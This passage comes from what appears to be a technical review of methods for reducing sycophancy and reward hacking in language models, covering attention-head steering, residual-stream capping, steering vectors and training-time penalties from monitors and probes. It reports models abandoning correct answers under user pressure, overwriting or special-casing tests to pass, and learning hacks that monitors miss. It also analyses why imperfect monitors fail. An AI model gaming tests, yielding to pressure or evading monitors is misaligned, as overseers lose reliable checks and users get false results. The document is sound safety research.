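| Scale the output by 0.5 | 0.60 | 1.4 |
| Bias of −2 | 0.17 | 0.43 |
| Bias of −1.25 | 0.30 | 1.15 |
| Halve the value vector of the user's answer | 0.60 | 1.3 |

The same bias would lower a weight of 0.05 to 0.007 but a weight of 0.99 only to 0.93. Halving a weight of 0.99 takes a bias of about −4.6. A uniform bias therefore has the smallest proportional effect on the heads that attend almost exclusively to the user's opinion, and these may be the heads that matter most.

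The last row of the table shows an alternative from *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026), which is to scale a token's value vector. This changes only that token's contribution, whereas a bias also changes the weights of every other token. The size of the bias can affect which tokens gain or lose weight. *Inherited Heads* (2026) studied audio models with a positive bias on one segment of a recording. With a bias of 2, 82% of the added attention came from the other segments. With a bias of 10,000, only 17% came from them, and most of the rest came from the prompt and the attention sink, a position where heads put attention they do not otherwise use.

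### Heads, MLPs and the residual stream compared

*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* comes closest to testing Sahoo and Junkin's claim, because it applies the same steering formula to heads, MLPs and the residual stream. The researchers asked Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B questions from TruthfulQA, a dataset built around common misconceptions, and then told each model that its answer seemed wrong. GPT-4o graded the answers before and after this challenge. The sycophancy rate is the share of correct answers that became incorrect.

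The researchers trained probes to distinguish sycophantic replies from firm ones. In Gemma, the best residual-stream probe was 99.6% accurate and the best MLP probe 97.3%. When they probed each attention head separately, only a small group in the middle layers gave high accuracy. A probe that reads the reply could score well just by recognising apologies, because in the researchers' example the sycophantic reply opens with an apology and the firm one does not.

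They ranked the heads by probe accuracy, then searched over how many to steer and how strongly. For the MLPs and the residual stream, they mostly steered one layer at a time. The system prompt in the table was an instruction to stay truthful and not to agree blindly.

| Edit | Gemma: sycophancy rate | Gemma: accuracy after challenge | Llama: sycophancy rate | Llama: accuracy after challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
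| None | 40.7% | 42.6% | 51.7% | 37.2% |
| System prompt | 40.7% | 48.1% | 37.5% | 48.2% |
| Random direction in heads | 45.1% | 42.7% | 42.7% | 39.0% |
| Random direction in MLP | 42.6% | 45.1% | 44.7% | 42.0% |
| Probe direction in heads | 34.4% | 53.6% | 25.0% | 49.3% |
| Probe direction in MLP | 43.9% | 39.6% | 44.4% | 39.8% |
| Probe direction in residual stream | 41.2% | 46.9% | 44.2% | 39.0% |

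None of the probe directions changed accuracy before the challenge by more than 2.4 points. Steering the heads gave the lowest sycophancy rate in both models, but the evidence is much stronger for Llama. The percentages fit a test set of 164 questions, which means Llama abandoned 44 of 85 correct answers without the edit and 21 of 84 with it. With random directions in the heads, it abandoned 38 of 89. Gemma abandoned 35 of 86 without the edit and 31 of 90 with it, a difference that could easily be chance. With the edit, Gemma also gave 18 more correct answers after the challenge, but ten of these replaced initially wrong answers, so those ten are not cases of resisting the user.

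The search over settings may have exaggerated the benefit for Llama. When the researchers reused the same settings on a different split of TruthfulQA, with a different grader, accuracy after the challenge rose by 9.7 points in Gemma but only 3.6 in Llama. (Their table labels these figures as sycophancy rates, but the text makes sense only if they are accuracies.) On two other question sets, steering the heads lowered the sycophancy rate by 0.9 to 7.6 points.

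The comparison between sites was also unequal. The researchers do not report matching the size of the disturbance, and their results tables include no random direction for the residual stream. When they steered several MLP layers in Llama, they kept the strength per layer at −10, so adding layers also increased the total disturbance. With four layers, accuracy before the challenge fell from 51.8% to 41.5%. A weaker strength per layer might have worked better.

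Even if steering heads worked better than steering the residual stream in a fair comparison, that would not show that the reliance is located in attention. In Llama, adding a fixed vector $d_h$ to a head's output adds another fixed vector, $W_O d_h$, to the residual stream. Adding each layer's sum of these vectors directly to the residual stream after the attention step would have exactly the same effect. (Gemma rescales the attention output before adding it to the residual stream, so the match there is not exact.) For Llama, the experiment therefore compares ways of finding a direction, and probing individual heads found a better one than probing the whole residual stream did.

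The researchers suggest that steering works by reducing attention to the user's disagreement. The heads with the most accurate probes did attend mostly to the disagreement and to the model's own apology. But adding a constant to a head's output does not change that head's attention pattern, although it can change the patterns in later layers.

He and colleagues tried this kind of head steering on five other models. After the model had answered a question, the user made an unsupported claim, supplied a passage that supported a different answer, or did both. They measured selectivity, the rate at which the model adopts the passage's answer minus the rate at which it adopts the user's claim. Head steering changed selectivity by between −4.1 and +2.3 points, while a prompt that explained how to treat claims and passages raised it by 13 to 32 points. Steering could reduce sycophancy without changing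 selectivity if it lowered both rates equally. Still, the result makes it less likely that head steering reliably corrects sycophancy across models.

### Steering only when a head strays

A fixed push also affects tokens at which the model is doing nothing wrong. Li, Guruprasad and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold-Guided Attention Steering*, correct a head only when its output resembles its output in failed attempts. They collect correct and incorrect solutions to the same problems and find the few directions along which the head's average output differs most between them. Stacking these directions as the rows of a matrix $B$, and writing $\mu$ for the head's average output in correct solutions, the correction is

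$$z' = z - \alpha B^{\top} B\,(z - \mu).$$

The correction is applied only when $z - \mu$ is large enough along the targeted directions. With $\alpha = 1$, it removes the whole deviation along those directions and leaves the rest of the head's output intact. It can therefore erase a difference between the head's outputs on two inputs, which adding the same vector to every output cannot do.

On 500 maths problems, the full correction raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 47.8% to 53.0%, whether it was applied to one head or three. Partial corrections scored between 49.2% and 50.2%. However, Li and colleagues seem to have chosen the strength using the same problems, and a three-point gap could be due to chance. A fixed push did clearer harm, reducing accuracy to between 21% and 31% at the highest strength they tried.

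None of these tasks involved a proxy. One could fit the same correction to honest and cheating programs, but the correction would need to distinguish cheating from ordinary mistakes, because both make programs fail the hidden tests.

### Why half an edit can do less than half the work

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* tested whether editing attention heads could reduce a model's compliance with jailbreaks. The researchers shortlisted heads by measuring their activations, then removed candidates on a training set to find those that mattered most. Scaling these heads' outputs or biasing their attention had weak and inconsistent effects. Removing the outputs entirely reduced compliance much more on new prompts, and behaviour on harmless requests stayed near normal. Because the study concerned jailbreaks, its results may not carry over to sycophancy.

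The comparison favours removal because the researchers selected heads by the effect of removing them. Of the scaling factors they tried (0.5, 1.5 and 2), only 0.5 weakens a head, and a factor of 0.1 might have done nearly as much as removal. In another of the paper's experiments, jailbreaks drew attention away from the underlying request by about the same amount whether the model complied or refused. Undoing that shift would therefore not necessarily change the outcome, which may explain why attention biases had a weak effect.

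The researchers did not test why partial edits failed, but a transformer could produce this pattern in several ways. One is that later layers rescale the residual stream before they read it. Suppose the edited head contributes 8 units in one direction and everything else contributes 6 at right angles to it. The total length is 10, so the head's part is 0.8 after rescaling. Halving the head's output leaves 4 units out of a total length of 7.2, or 0.55 after rescaling. The signal that later layers read therefore falls by 31% instead of 50%, whereas removing the head brings it to zero.

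A partial edit can have no effect or the same effect as full removal, depending on how the heads combine. In the earlier toy reward model where either of two heads can back up the other, the flattery bonus depends on $\min(1, a + b)$. Halving both signals leaves their sum at 1, so the answer keeps its full score of 8, while removing both lowers the score to 2. In the version that requires both heads, the bonus depends on $\max(0, a + b - 1)$, so halving both signals eliminates it, just as removing them does.

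Picking the highest-scoring answer also introduces a threshold. Suppose a head adds 2.8 to the score of the user's answer, and without the head the correct answer would lead by 1. With the head, the user's answer leads by 1.8. Halving the head's output cuts this lead to 0.4, so the model still agrees with the user. The answer changes only when the output is multiplied by a factor below about 0.36. An experimenter who records only the answers would see no effect from halving the output, even though it removes half of the head's contribution to the score.

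To tell these explanations apart, one could lower the factor from 1 to 0 in small steps and record the scores before the final softmax. If the scores fall steadily but the answer changes suddenly, the likely cause is a threshold in how the answer is chosen. If the scores barely move until the factor is low, backup heads or rescaling would explain the result better. Removal's larger effect may also come partly from the general disturbance that zeroing a head can cause.

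### Turning down the user's words throughout the model

He et al. found that partial suppression had a strong, graded effect. They first prompt the model to quote any unsupported pressure from the user and any relevant information in the prompt. While the model answers, they multiply the softmax terms of the pressure tokens by a factor below 1 and increase attention to the information, without selecting particular heads. Some of the models also have linear-attention layers, which write tokens into a running memory without a softmax. In those layers, they weaken the writing of the pressure tokens instead.

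They varied the factor for Qwen3.5-9B and kept the boost to the information the same in every edited run:

| Factor on the pressure tokens | Equivalent bias | Answers that follow the user's wrong claim | Accuracy when the user endorses the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | – | 24.5% | 97.3% |
| 0.5 | −0.69 | 14.6% | 99.5% |
| 0.3 | −1.20 | 6.0% | 97.8% |
| 0.2 | −1.61 | 4.7% | 96.7% |
| 0.1 | −2.30 | 2.7% | 92.9% |
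| 0 | Complete mask | 1.9% | 92.9% |

A factor of 0.3 eliminated three quarters of the errors without reducing accuracy when the user was right. A complete mask eliminated slightly more but lowered that accuracy by 4.4 points. Applying the 0.3 factor to the same number of randomly chosen tokens left the model following the wrong claim 30.2% of the time, so the choice of tokens matters.

This approach may have succeeded where biasing a few heads failed because it reduces every head's access to the user's claim. The jailbreak experiment also used different models and targeted a different behaviour, so this explanation needs a direct test. As with masking the cue, the success is weak evidence that the reliance is located in attention.

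Having the model rewrite the prompt to remove irrelevant content is another way to keep the user's claim from influencing the answer. This cut the rate of following wrong claims to 9.3%, but it also cut the rate of adopting the answer in a supplied passage from 50.5% to 31.3%, whereas the attention edit raised it to 60.2%. Adopting the passage's answer is an odd measure of success because many of the passages were deliberately false, so it tests whether the model uses supplied text rather than whether it answers correctly.

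The accuracy figures also don't show whether the edited model ignores valid corrections, which is the side effect a developer would worry about most, because He and colleagues kept only questions that the unedited model had answered correctly without help. When the user endorses the right answer to such a question, the model can ignore the user and still be right. A better test would use questions that the model gets wrong and have the user correct it.

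## Editing the residual stream

Attention edits that reduce the influence of a user's claim depend on knowing where the claim is in the prompt. A coding agent's decision to cheat has no such known position, because it can form over hours of reasoning and failed test runs. Researchers who want to prevent cheating often edit the residual stream instead. They look for a direction along which the model's activations move when it is about to cheat, then change the activations along that direction while the model runs. Sahoo and Junkin consider residual stream edits unreliable and "more invasive" than attention edits.

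### How to build a direction

The usual method is a difference of means: the average activation over examples of the behaviour minus the average over examples without it.

Meek and colleagues had 103 transcripts of Qwen3.5-27B working on programming problems with corrupted tests, 42 of which ended in a successful hack. Another language model, GLM-5, labelled the sentences in which the model was hacking and those in which it declined to, for instance by deciding to submit honest code that would fail. Using 24 of the hacked transcripts, the researchers subtracted the average activation of the rest of each transcript's reasoning from that of its hacking sentences. Comparing sentences within one transcript keeps differences between problems out of the result. They averaged these differences to get a hacking vector, built a declining vector in the same way, scaled both to length 1, and took the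 direction of their difference:

$$u = \frac{\hat v_{\text{hack}} - \hat v_{\text{decline}}}{\lVert \hat v_{\text{hack}} - \hat v_{\text{decline}} \rVert}.$$

They did this at every fourth layer and chose layer 35, where the direction best separated hacking from declining in held-out transcripts.

Subtracting the declining vector matters because the two vectors overlap, with a cosine of 0.35. Both kinds of sentence tend to appear when the model is about to finish its turn, so suppressing the hacking vector alone might also discourage the model from finishing. The subtraction doesn't completely remove the link with finishing. Meek and colleagues built a separate direction for being close to the next action, and its cosine with $u$ was −0.24. Pushing against $u$ therefore also pushes the model somewhat towards finishing. On a problem with impossible tests, a model that gives up sooner has less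 time to think of a cheat, which could explain part of any fall in the hack rate.

One can also find a vector by optimisation. Meek and colleagues froze the model's weights and adjusted a vector, starting from a random direction. Their objective lowered the probability of 108 sentences from the model's own transcripts in which it committed to a hack, and raised the probability of replacements such as "I should not hack the tests." They stopped adjusting for each sentence once its loss reached a target, so that a few examples could not push the vector far enough to make the model incoherent.

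A vector found this way may correct the model without representing anything the model uses when it cheats. It could work by inserting the thought that cheating is wrong, much as a prompt would. When the researchers translated the directions into tokens, $u$ was closest to words such as "trick" and "disguised", but they could not interpret the tokens for the optimised vectors.

### Four operations on the same direction

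Let $v$ be a direction of length 1 and $h$ a token's residual-stream vector. The projection $v \cdot h$ measures how far $h$ points along $v$. Capping sets an upper limit $t$ on the projection:

$$h' = h - \max(0,\ v \cdot h - t)\,v.$$

With $v = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $t = 4$, a token with $h = (10, 5)$ has a projection of 6 + 4 = 10, which is 6 above the threshold. The cap subtracts $6v = (3.6, 4.8)$ and leaves $(6.4, 0.2)$, whose projection is exactly 4. A token with $h = (2, 1)$ has a projection of 2, which is below the threshold, so the maximum in the formula is 0 and the cap leaves the token unchanged.

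| Operation | Formula | Projection of 10 becomes | Projection of 2 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition with $s = -6$ | $h + sv$ | 4 | −4 |
| Projection removal | $h - (v \cdot h)\,v$ | 0 | 0 |
| Cap at 4 | $h - \max(0,\ v \cdot h - t)\,v$ | 4 | 2 |
| Floor at 4 | $h + \max(0,\ t - v \cdot h)\,v$ | 10 | 4 |

Addition preserves the gap of 8 between the two tokens, while projection removal erases it. The cap shrinks the gap to 2, and its main advantage is that it leaves the ordinary token unchanged. A floor is useful for the opposite purpose, guaranteeing a minimum of something desirable.

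A cap's selectivity depends on its threshold $t$. If $t is so low that every token's projection exceeds it, the cap sets every projection to $t$, which is equivalent to removing the projection and adding a constant vector $tv$.

Meek and colleagues had reason to try capping because the highest projection onto $u$ among the tokens before a tool call predicted a hack better than the average projection did. If brief spikes lead to hacks, clipping the spikes might be enough to prevent them.

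Meek and colleagues took the method from *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), which used it to keep chat models close to their default assistant persona. The "cap" in that paper is a minimum, so it corresponds to the floor in the table. Lu and colleagues set it at the 25th percentile of the projections they had observed and had to apply it at several layers at once to get a useful effect, whereas Meek and colleagues edited only one layer. Such thresholds may not work on other material. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports that thresholds calibrated in English do not transfer to other languages.

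### Results on corrupted tests

Meek and colleagues tested the edits on 30 problems, running each twice. They applied the edits at every reasoning token the model generated, and ran the model on the original versions of the same problems to check its programming ability. They also tried a written instruction and a third kind of direction, built from sentences in which the model cited that instruction. The table gives selected results, with 90% confidence intervals in brackets.

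| Edit | Hack rate | Honest submissions | Original problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% (18–37) | 60% | 75% (65–83) |
| Cap on $u$ at 0 | 10% (5–18) | 67% | 75% (65–83) |
| Cap on $u$ at −8 | 3% (1–10) | 72% | 77% (67–84) |
| Cap on $u$ at −16 | 0% (0–4) | 85% | 73% (63–82) |
| Addition of $-4u$ | 2% (0–7) | 88% | 70% (60–79) |
| Addition of optimised vector, strength 16 | 0% (0–4) | 92% | 82% (72–88) |
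| Addition of optimised vector, strength 20 | 0% (0–4) | 95% | 72% (61–80) |
| Floor on instruction direction at 16.5 | 10% (5–18) | 58% | 73% (63–82) |
| Written instruction | 2% (0–7) | 78% | 77% (67–84) |

The model hacked in 16 of the 60 runs without an edit and in at most two with the better edits. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, even though runs on the same problem are not independent, which makes the intervals a little too narrow. The experiment is too small to rank the better edits against each other. If an edit's true hack rate were 5%, there would still be about a 1 in 20 chance of seeing no hacks in 60 runs.

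The increase in the solve rate from 75% to 82% is probably due to chance. The model solved four more problems out of 60, and the same vector gave 77% at strength 12 and 72% at strength 20. Meek and colleagues can reasonably claim that the edit did no large damage, but they have little evidence that it improved the model's programming.

In these results, adding a suitable multiple of $-u$ eliminated the hacks as well as capping did, at a similar solve rate. Capping might still be better on tasks that the experiment didn't include, because it changes fewer tokens.

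Judging some edits by hack rate alone exaggerates their benefit. With the cap at −8, hacks fell by 14 but honest submissions rose by only seven. The number of remaining runs, which include those that never submitted anything, rose from eight to 15. With the optimised vector at strength 16, there were only five such runs, so that edit mostly replaced hacks with honest submissions.

The written instruction reached 2% without access to the model's internals, which weakens the case for editing. It forbids special-casing and requires the model to report impossible tests and make a fresh check after every failed test run. Meek and colleagues argue that such a prompt is fragile, because most of the benefit disappeared when they added a message from the "task owner" saying that the only goal was to pass the tests. They do not report trying the same message against the residual-stream edits, so it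 is unclear whether those would hold up better. The message also changes the task. If the owner only wants the tests to pass, a program that special-cases them arguably does what the owner asked.

The sentence labels are also imperfect. GLM-5's hacking labels had an F1 score of 0.784 against human labels (1 is perfect agreement), so some of the examples used to compute $u$ were probably mislabelled. GLM-5 also judged which submissions were honest. The hack rate should depend less on the judge, because a submission can pass the corrupted tests only by hacking. All of these results come from a single model.

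### Transfer beyond programming

Meek and colleagues then tried the edits on 400 non-coding prompts from *School of Reward Hacks*, a dataset in which each prompt states a grading rule that the model can exploit, for instance by stuffing an answer with keywords. They used 91 prompts to choose the edit strengths and the other 309 for the test.

| Edit | Hack rate | Honest and complete answers | Broken answers |
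|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42% (38–47) | 54% | 4% |
| Addition of $-24u$ | 28% (24–32) | 72% | 1% |
| Optimised vector from the coding experiment | 23% (19–27) | 67% | 11% |
| Optimised vector with new replacement sentences, strength 24 | 12% (10–16) | 82% | 6% |
| Optimised vector with new replacement sentences, strength 28 | 6% (4–8) | 83% | 11% |

The direction $u$ removed about a third of the hacks without causing more broken answers (ones that are empty, cut off or stuck in a loop), which is decent evidence that it captures something more general than cheating on unit tests. But it needed six times the strength that had nearly eliminated hacking on the coding problems, and still removed a much smaller share of the hacks. Meek and colleagues had trained the two most effective vectors with replacement sentences better suited to these prompts, so those vectors weren't direct transfers.

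An experiment with fiction suggests how general the direction is. The model wrote short stories in which the main character is asked a question and an honest answer would hurt them, such as whether a broken stereo was working before it was shipped. Averaged over six plots, the character lied in a third of the stories without an edit. Adding $16u$ raised this to 56%, while subtracting $16u$ lowered it only to 27%. In the job interview plot, subtracting $16u$ raised the share of stories with a lie from 70% to 90%.

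So $u$ seems to be related to trickery in general. A developer who constantly pushed against it might also change how the model writes fiction, and the benefit seen in one setting may not occur in another.

### A direction built without examples of hacking

A direction built from hacking transcripts may pick up features of cheating code that are unrelated to why the model cheats. Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *Breaking Bad* by using stories about everyday tasks, such as tuning a piano or merging code. Their models wrote 1,774 stories in which a task went well or badly, without using emotional words or stating how the task was going. The difference between the average activations for the two kinds of story gave a direction that they call task badness.

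To check it, they showed the models a failed test, with a sentence stating how many times the fix had failed and how many seconds the test had taken. The projection rose with the number of failures, up to about ten, but did not respond in the same way to the number of seconds. In Qwen3.6-27B, it also rose during the ten turns before a hack, from about 3.8% to 6.1% of the residual-stream vector's length, and fell afterward.

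They then subtracted the direction at layer 51 while Qwen worked on a programming task with contradictory tests. They express the strength of the subtraction as a fraction of the residual-stream vector's length.

| Strength | Runs that cheated | Replies to a rejection that noted the contradiction, in runs without a hack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | Not reported |
| −0.125 | 83% | Not reported |
| −0.25 | 39% | 99% |
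| −0.375 | 10% | 54% |
| −0.5 | 0% | 10% |

At −0.25, the edit worked as a developer would hope. The model still recognised that the tests were impossible but kept submitting honest fixes until it reached the limit. At −0.5, it stopped cheating because it no longer registered its failures. In 13 of 20 runs, it repeatedly reported that a test had passed right after receiving a message that the test had failed.

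The usual capability check missed this problem because it used the ordinary version of the same task, which the model solved in all 20 attempts at −0.5. Mistaking failure for success does no harm when the model has actually succeeded. Meek and colleagues' measures could miss the same problem, because their judge of honest submissions assessed only the submitted code, not the model's claims about it. An evaluation of either edit should therefore include tasks where success depends on detecting a failure.

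Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues also tested a random direction, a control missing from Meek and colleagues' tables. At a strength of −0.25, the random direction left the cheating rate at its baseline, and a direction for nostalgia lowered it to 83%. Subtracting a direction for task impossibility lowered it to 80%. The task badness direction therefore had a much larger effect than would be expected from disturbing the model alone.

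They cite Anthropic's 2026 research on emotion concepts as evidence that a representation of desperation can cause reward hacking, and their own tests support this. Subtracting a desperation direction lowered cheating from 97% to 64%. On a second task, where the unedited model cheated 41% of the time, adding the desperation direction raised the rate to 83%, about as much as adding task badness did (87%). They also split task badness into an emotional part and a remainder and applied each at the same strength. The emotional part lowered cheating to 33%, and the remainder lowered it only to 70%. A blend of negative emotions seems to have a stronger effect than desperation alone.

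These figures come from repeated runs on two programming tasks, so they are a poor estimate of the effect on an average task. The edits that worked were also about ten times as large as the natural rise before a hack. Edits this large can change the model's behaviour even if ordinary variation in task badness explains only some of its cheating.

The edits had less uniform effects in other models. In GPT-OSS-20B, subtracting task badness lowered the rate of calling a forbidden answer function from 18.7% to 4.0%, but adding it did not raise the rate. In Gemma-4-31B, subtracting it lowered cheating on an impossible coding task from 42% to 20%. Neither task badness nor desperation had an effect on a business task in which copying a competitor's work counted as cheating. The rules of that task were ambiguous, so Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues suggest that the edit affects only cheating that the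 model recognises as forbidden. Repeating the task with clear rules would test this.

Another approach is to use such directions to detect hacking. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues report that Bergen and colleagues (2026) trained probes on hacking behaviour itself, which caught hacks that monitors of the model's written reasoning missed. As with any probe, though, a direction that detects hacks well won't necessarily work well for editing.

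### Cases in which much of the hacking remained

The best example of this gap is in Wu and Tang's *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026). They trained two small models by reinforcement learning on programming problems and allowed them to rewrite the tests. Beforehand, they had built a "shortcut" direction from pairs of everyday sentences, one about gaming a measure and the other about doing the job properly. A randomly chosen hack scored higher on this direction than a randomly chosen honest attempt about 97% of the time.

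One version of the training removed any positive projection onto this direction whenever the model generated an attempt, capping the projection at zero. After training, Phi-4-mini still hacked 72.3% of the time, compared with 99.9% without the edit, and Llama-3.2-3B hacked 53.4% of the time, compared with 78.9%. So the models did not need this direction to hack, even though it distinguished hacks almost perfectly.

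Wu and Tang attribute this to the model's ability to route around the blocked direction. This is plausible, because training kept rewarding any hack that succeeded despite the edit. The threshold may also have been too lenient, since zero was the weakest cap on $u$ that Meek and colleagues tried. In either case, the edit was made while the model was learning to hack. After training, the model is no longer rewarded for getting around an edit, so the result is weak evidence against post-hoc correction.

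Wilhelm and Kao (2026) edited models that had already learned to hack, in *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States*. They fine-tuned Qwen models on different mixtures of harmless and reward-hacking examples, then put them in a text-based household game with extra actions, such as choosing an easy grader or falsely claiming to have finished. Subtracting a reward-hacking direction reduced these exploits in some of the models trained on mixtures. They published results for selected settings and left out the scores before the edit, so the size of the improvement is hard to judge.

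Their measurements also show why editing one direction may not be enough. The model trained only on reward hacks had the highest average score on an internal hacking detector, 0.97, but exploited the game in 1.9% of its actions. A model trained on an even mixture scored 0.89 and exploited the game in 45% of its actions. Wilhelm and Kao conclude that the activation reflects a general tendency and that the situation affects whether the model acts on it. They call the edit a way to test whether the direction is relevant and do not claim it is a complete mitigation.

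Representation edits greatly reduced hacking in Qwen3.5-27B and, on at least one task each, in Qwen3.6-27B, GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma-4-31B, so the claim that they generally fail is hard to defend. They did not work consistently, however, given Gemma's business task and the uneven results in the household game. No experiment here applied attention edits to the same hacking models, so there is no evidence that attention edits would have been more consistent.

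Representation edits are probably no more invasive than masking heads. A cap changes a single direction, and only at tokens where the activation along it exceeds the threshold, while masking a head removes everything it contributes at every token.

### Attention on both sides of an edit

Attention heads in earlier layers help write the residual stream vector that the experimenter edits, and heads in later layers read the result. A successful edit therefore can't show that attention is unimportant.

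A short calculation shows how a later head passes an edit on. The head multiplies each residual-stream vector it reads by a matrix $W_V$ to get a value vector, then combines the values using its attention weights $a_{ij}$ and the output matrix $W_O$. Suppose an edit adds $c_j v$ at each position $j$. If the attention weights stay the same, and one leaves aside the rescaling before each layer, the head's output $o_i$ at position $i$ becomes

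$$o_i' = o_i + \Big(\sum_j a_{ij} c_j\Big) W_O W_V v.$$

If the edit adds $-4v$ to the model's reasoning tokens, and a head puts 30% of its attention on those tokens, the sum in brackets is −1.2. A head that puts 90% on them passes on three times as much. The attention pattern therefore affects where the edit ends up, even if the edit doesn't change the pattern.

Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, added vectors that make a model refuse requests or stop refusing them, then traced how the effect travelled through three models. The vectors mostly changed what the attention heads transmitted and had little influence on which tokens they attended to. Holding every attention score at its unedited value reduced the effect by only 8.83%. The most important connections led mainly to the heads' values, the MLPs and the final step that scores the next token,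 and almost none led to queries or keys.

This may not hold for every direction or layer. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) describes steering vectors that draw heads' attention away from the tokens they had been focusing on, and proposes removing the parts of the vector that do so. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), a vector added at the second-to-last layer of a maths model worked through the MLP and the final scoring step, largely bypassing attention. Only one layer followed that edit, whereas 28 follow an edit at layer 35 of Qwen3.5-27B, which gives heads many more opportunities to pass it on.

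The computation before the edit is easier to measure. One can split the projection onto $u$ at layer 35 into contributions from each attention layer and MLP, just as attribution splits a reward model's score. Comparing these contributions between hacking and declining sentences would show which layers produce the capped difference, but Meek and colleagues do not report this calculation. Even if attention supplied most of the difference, its heads might only be relaying something that an MLP had computed at an earlier position. A stronger test would remove the component along $u$ from the attention outputs alone, then from the MLP outputs alone, and compare the hack rates. If both edits reduced hacking equally, the ability to cap the direction would not be evidence that either kind of component was more responsible.

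## Changing the weights by gradient

Most of the edits described so far act while the model runs. A gradient edit changes the weights through further training, so its effect persists without extra code at run time. Sahoo and Junkin claim that changing gradients does not consistently stop a model from using the proxy, but they do not define the edit, and several different procedures fit their description.

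Most of these procedures change one part of an ordinary training step. In GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, the model makes several attempts $y_1, \dots, y_n$ at a problem $x$. Leaving out some safeguards, the update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \sum_{i=1}^{n} A_i\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x), \qquad A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\mathrm{std}(r)}.$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $\eta$ for the step size, $r_i$ for the reward of attempt $i$ and $\bar r$ for the group's average reward. An attempt with an above-average reward has a positive advantage $A_i$, so the update makes it more likely.

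| Edit | What it changes | What the developer needs | Timing in the studies below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected reward | The reward of every attempt | A reward that no longer favours the proxy | Post-hoc correction |
| Penalty | The reward of flagged attempts | A way to recognise hacks | Prevention |
| Discarding | Which attempts enter the sum | A way to recognise hacks | Prevention |
| Restriction to components | Which weights can move | A list of components and examples of good behaviour | Post-hoc correction |
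| Gradient routing | Which weights flagged attempts can move | A way to recognise some of the hacks | Prevention |
| Projection | The activations that the gradient passes through | A direction for the unwanted concept | Prevention |

Prevention means editing the model while it is still learning from the flawed reward. Success at this does not show that developers can correct a model that already hacks the reward.

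### Penalising or discarding flagged attempts

In December 2025, a benchmark compared several of these edits on Qwen3-4B, a small language model. The model had to solve medium and hard programming problems from LeetCode. According to the prompt, a function called run_tests() would check the solution, but the model could exploit a loophole by defining this function itself, overwriting the real tests. A solution that passed earned 3 points, and correctly formatted code earned another 0.5.

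Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its answers. It discovered the loophole after about 80 to 100 steps, and by the end it hacked 79% of the time. In another 14% of cases it solved the problem but also overwrote the tests. A baseline model trained without the loophole hacked about 0% of the time.

The benchmark's penalty was 3 points, enough to cancel the reward for passing. Suppose a group contains one correct solution, one hack and two wrong answers:

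| Attempt | Original reward | Advantage without an edit | Advantage with the penalty | Advantage with discarding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | 3.5 | 1.00 | 1.73 | 1.41 |
| Hack | 3.5 | 1.00 | −0.58 | None |
| Each wrong answer | 0.5 | −1.00 | −0.58 | −0.71 |

Penalising the hack makes it less likely, while discarding it only stops the update from making it more likely. But if the group contained no correct solution, the penalised hack would get the same 0.5 reward as the wrong answers, so its advantage would be zero.

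With a monitor that always recognised hacks, the penalty kept the hack rate at about 0% and discarding kept it at 0.9%. Both models solved more problems than the baseline trained without the loophole. Discarding probably let a few hacks through because the monitor did not flag correct solutions that also overwrote the tests, so training could still reinforce the overwriting.

Realistic monitors make mistakes. When the researchers randomly flipped 10% of the labels, one of the three penalised runs learned to hack, and the average hack rate was 15%. A penalty based on a probe of the model's activations prevented hacking in all three runs, even though the probe was only about 80% accurate during training. A language model used as a judge was right only about half the time during training. Penalising the attempts it flagged still gave some protection, but discarding them let two of three runs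 learn to hack, and the model learned less programming with both methods. Across all monitors, lower accuracy went with worse programming.

A short calculation shows why a 90% accurate monitor may not be enough. A hack earns 0.5 points when the monitor catches it and 3.5 when it does not, or 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8 on average. That is more than the 0.5 for an ordinary wrong answer, so training can still favour hacking on problems the model can't solve. If the model solves a share $p$ of the problems honestly, and the monitor wrongly penalises 10% of its honest attempts, an honest attempt earns

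$$0.5 + 3p - 0.3 = 0.2 + 3p.$$

At a solve rate of 35%, an honest attempt earns an average reward of 1.25, compared with 0.8 for a hack. At 20%, about where the model started, both earn 0.8. A penalty of 4 points would lower the average reward for a hack to −0.1, but honest attempts that were wrongly flagged would also lose more.

Discarding flagged attempts has a different weakness. In one run, the monitor flagged over half of the attempts, so the few hacks it missed made up a large share of the remaining attempts, and the model quickly learned to hack.

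Three runs per setting is a small sample when, in most runs, the model hacks either heavily or hardly at all. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tested the same loophole again with ten runs per setting and twice as many training steps. This time, the model learned to hack in most runs despite penalties from a probe or a judge. In many of those runs, it learned to write hacks that the monitor missed.

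The two probes had different training data, which helps explain their conflicting results. The probe in the December benchmark was trained on hacks that used this loophole and two similar ones, while the standard probe in the later study was trained on relevant datasets from outside the task. When Wong and colleagues trained a probe on hacks from three earlier runs in the same environment, it suppressed hacking too. A penalty can therefore work well if the developer already has examples of the hack, but it is much less reliable against a hack that nobody has seen.

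The type of error also matters. Simulated monitors with 70% or 90% accuracy and purely random errors did at least as well as real monitors of similar or higher accuracy, because random errors contain no pattern for the model to learn. Raising the penalty suppressed more hacking, but when the penalty was twice the reward for a correct solution and proportional to the monitor's score, 40% of runs ended up producing almost only wrong answers. Easier problems made hacking less common even without a monitor, with 60% of runs learning to hack on the easiest set compared with all of them on the hardest.

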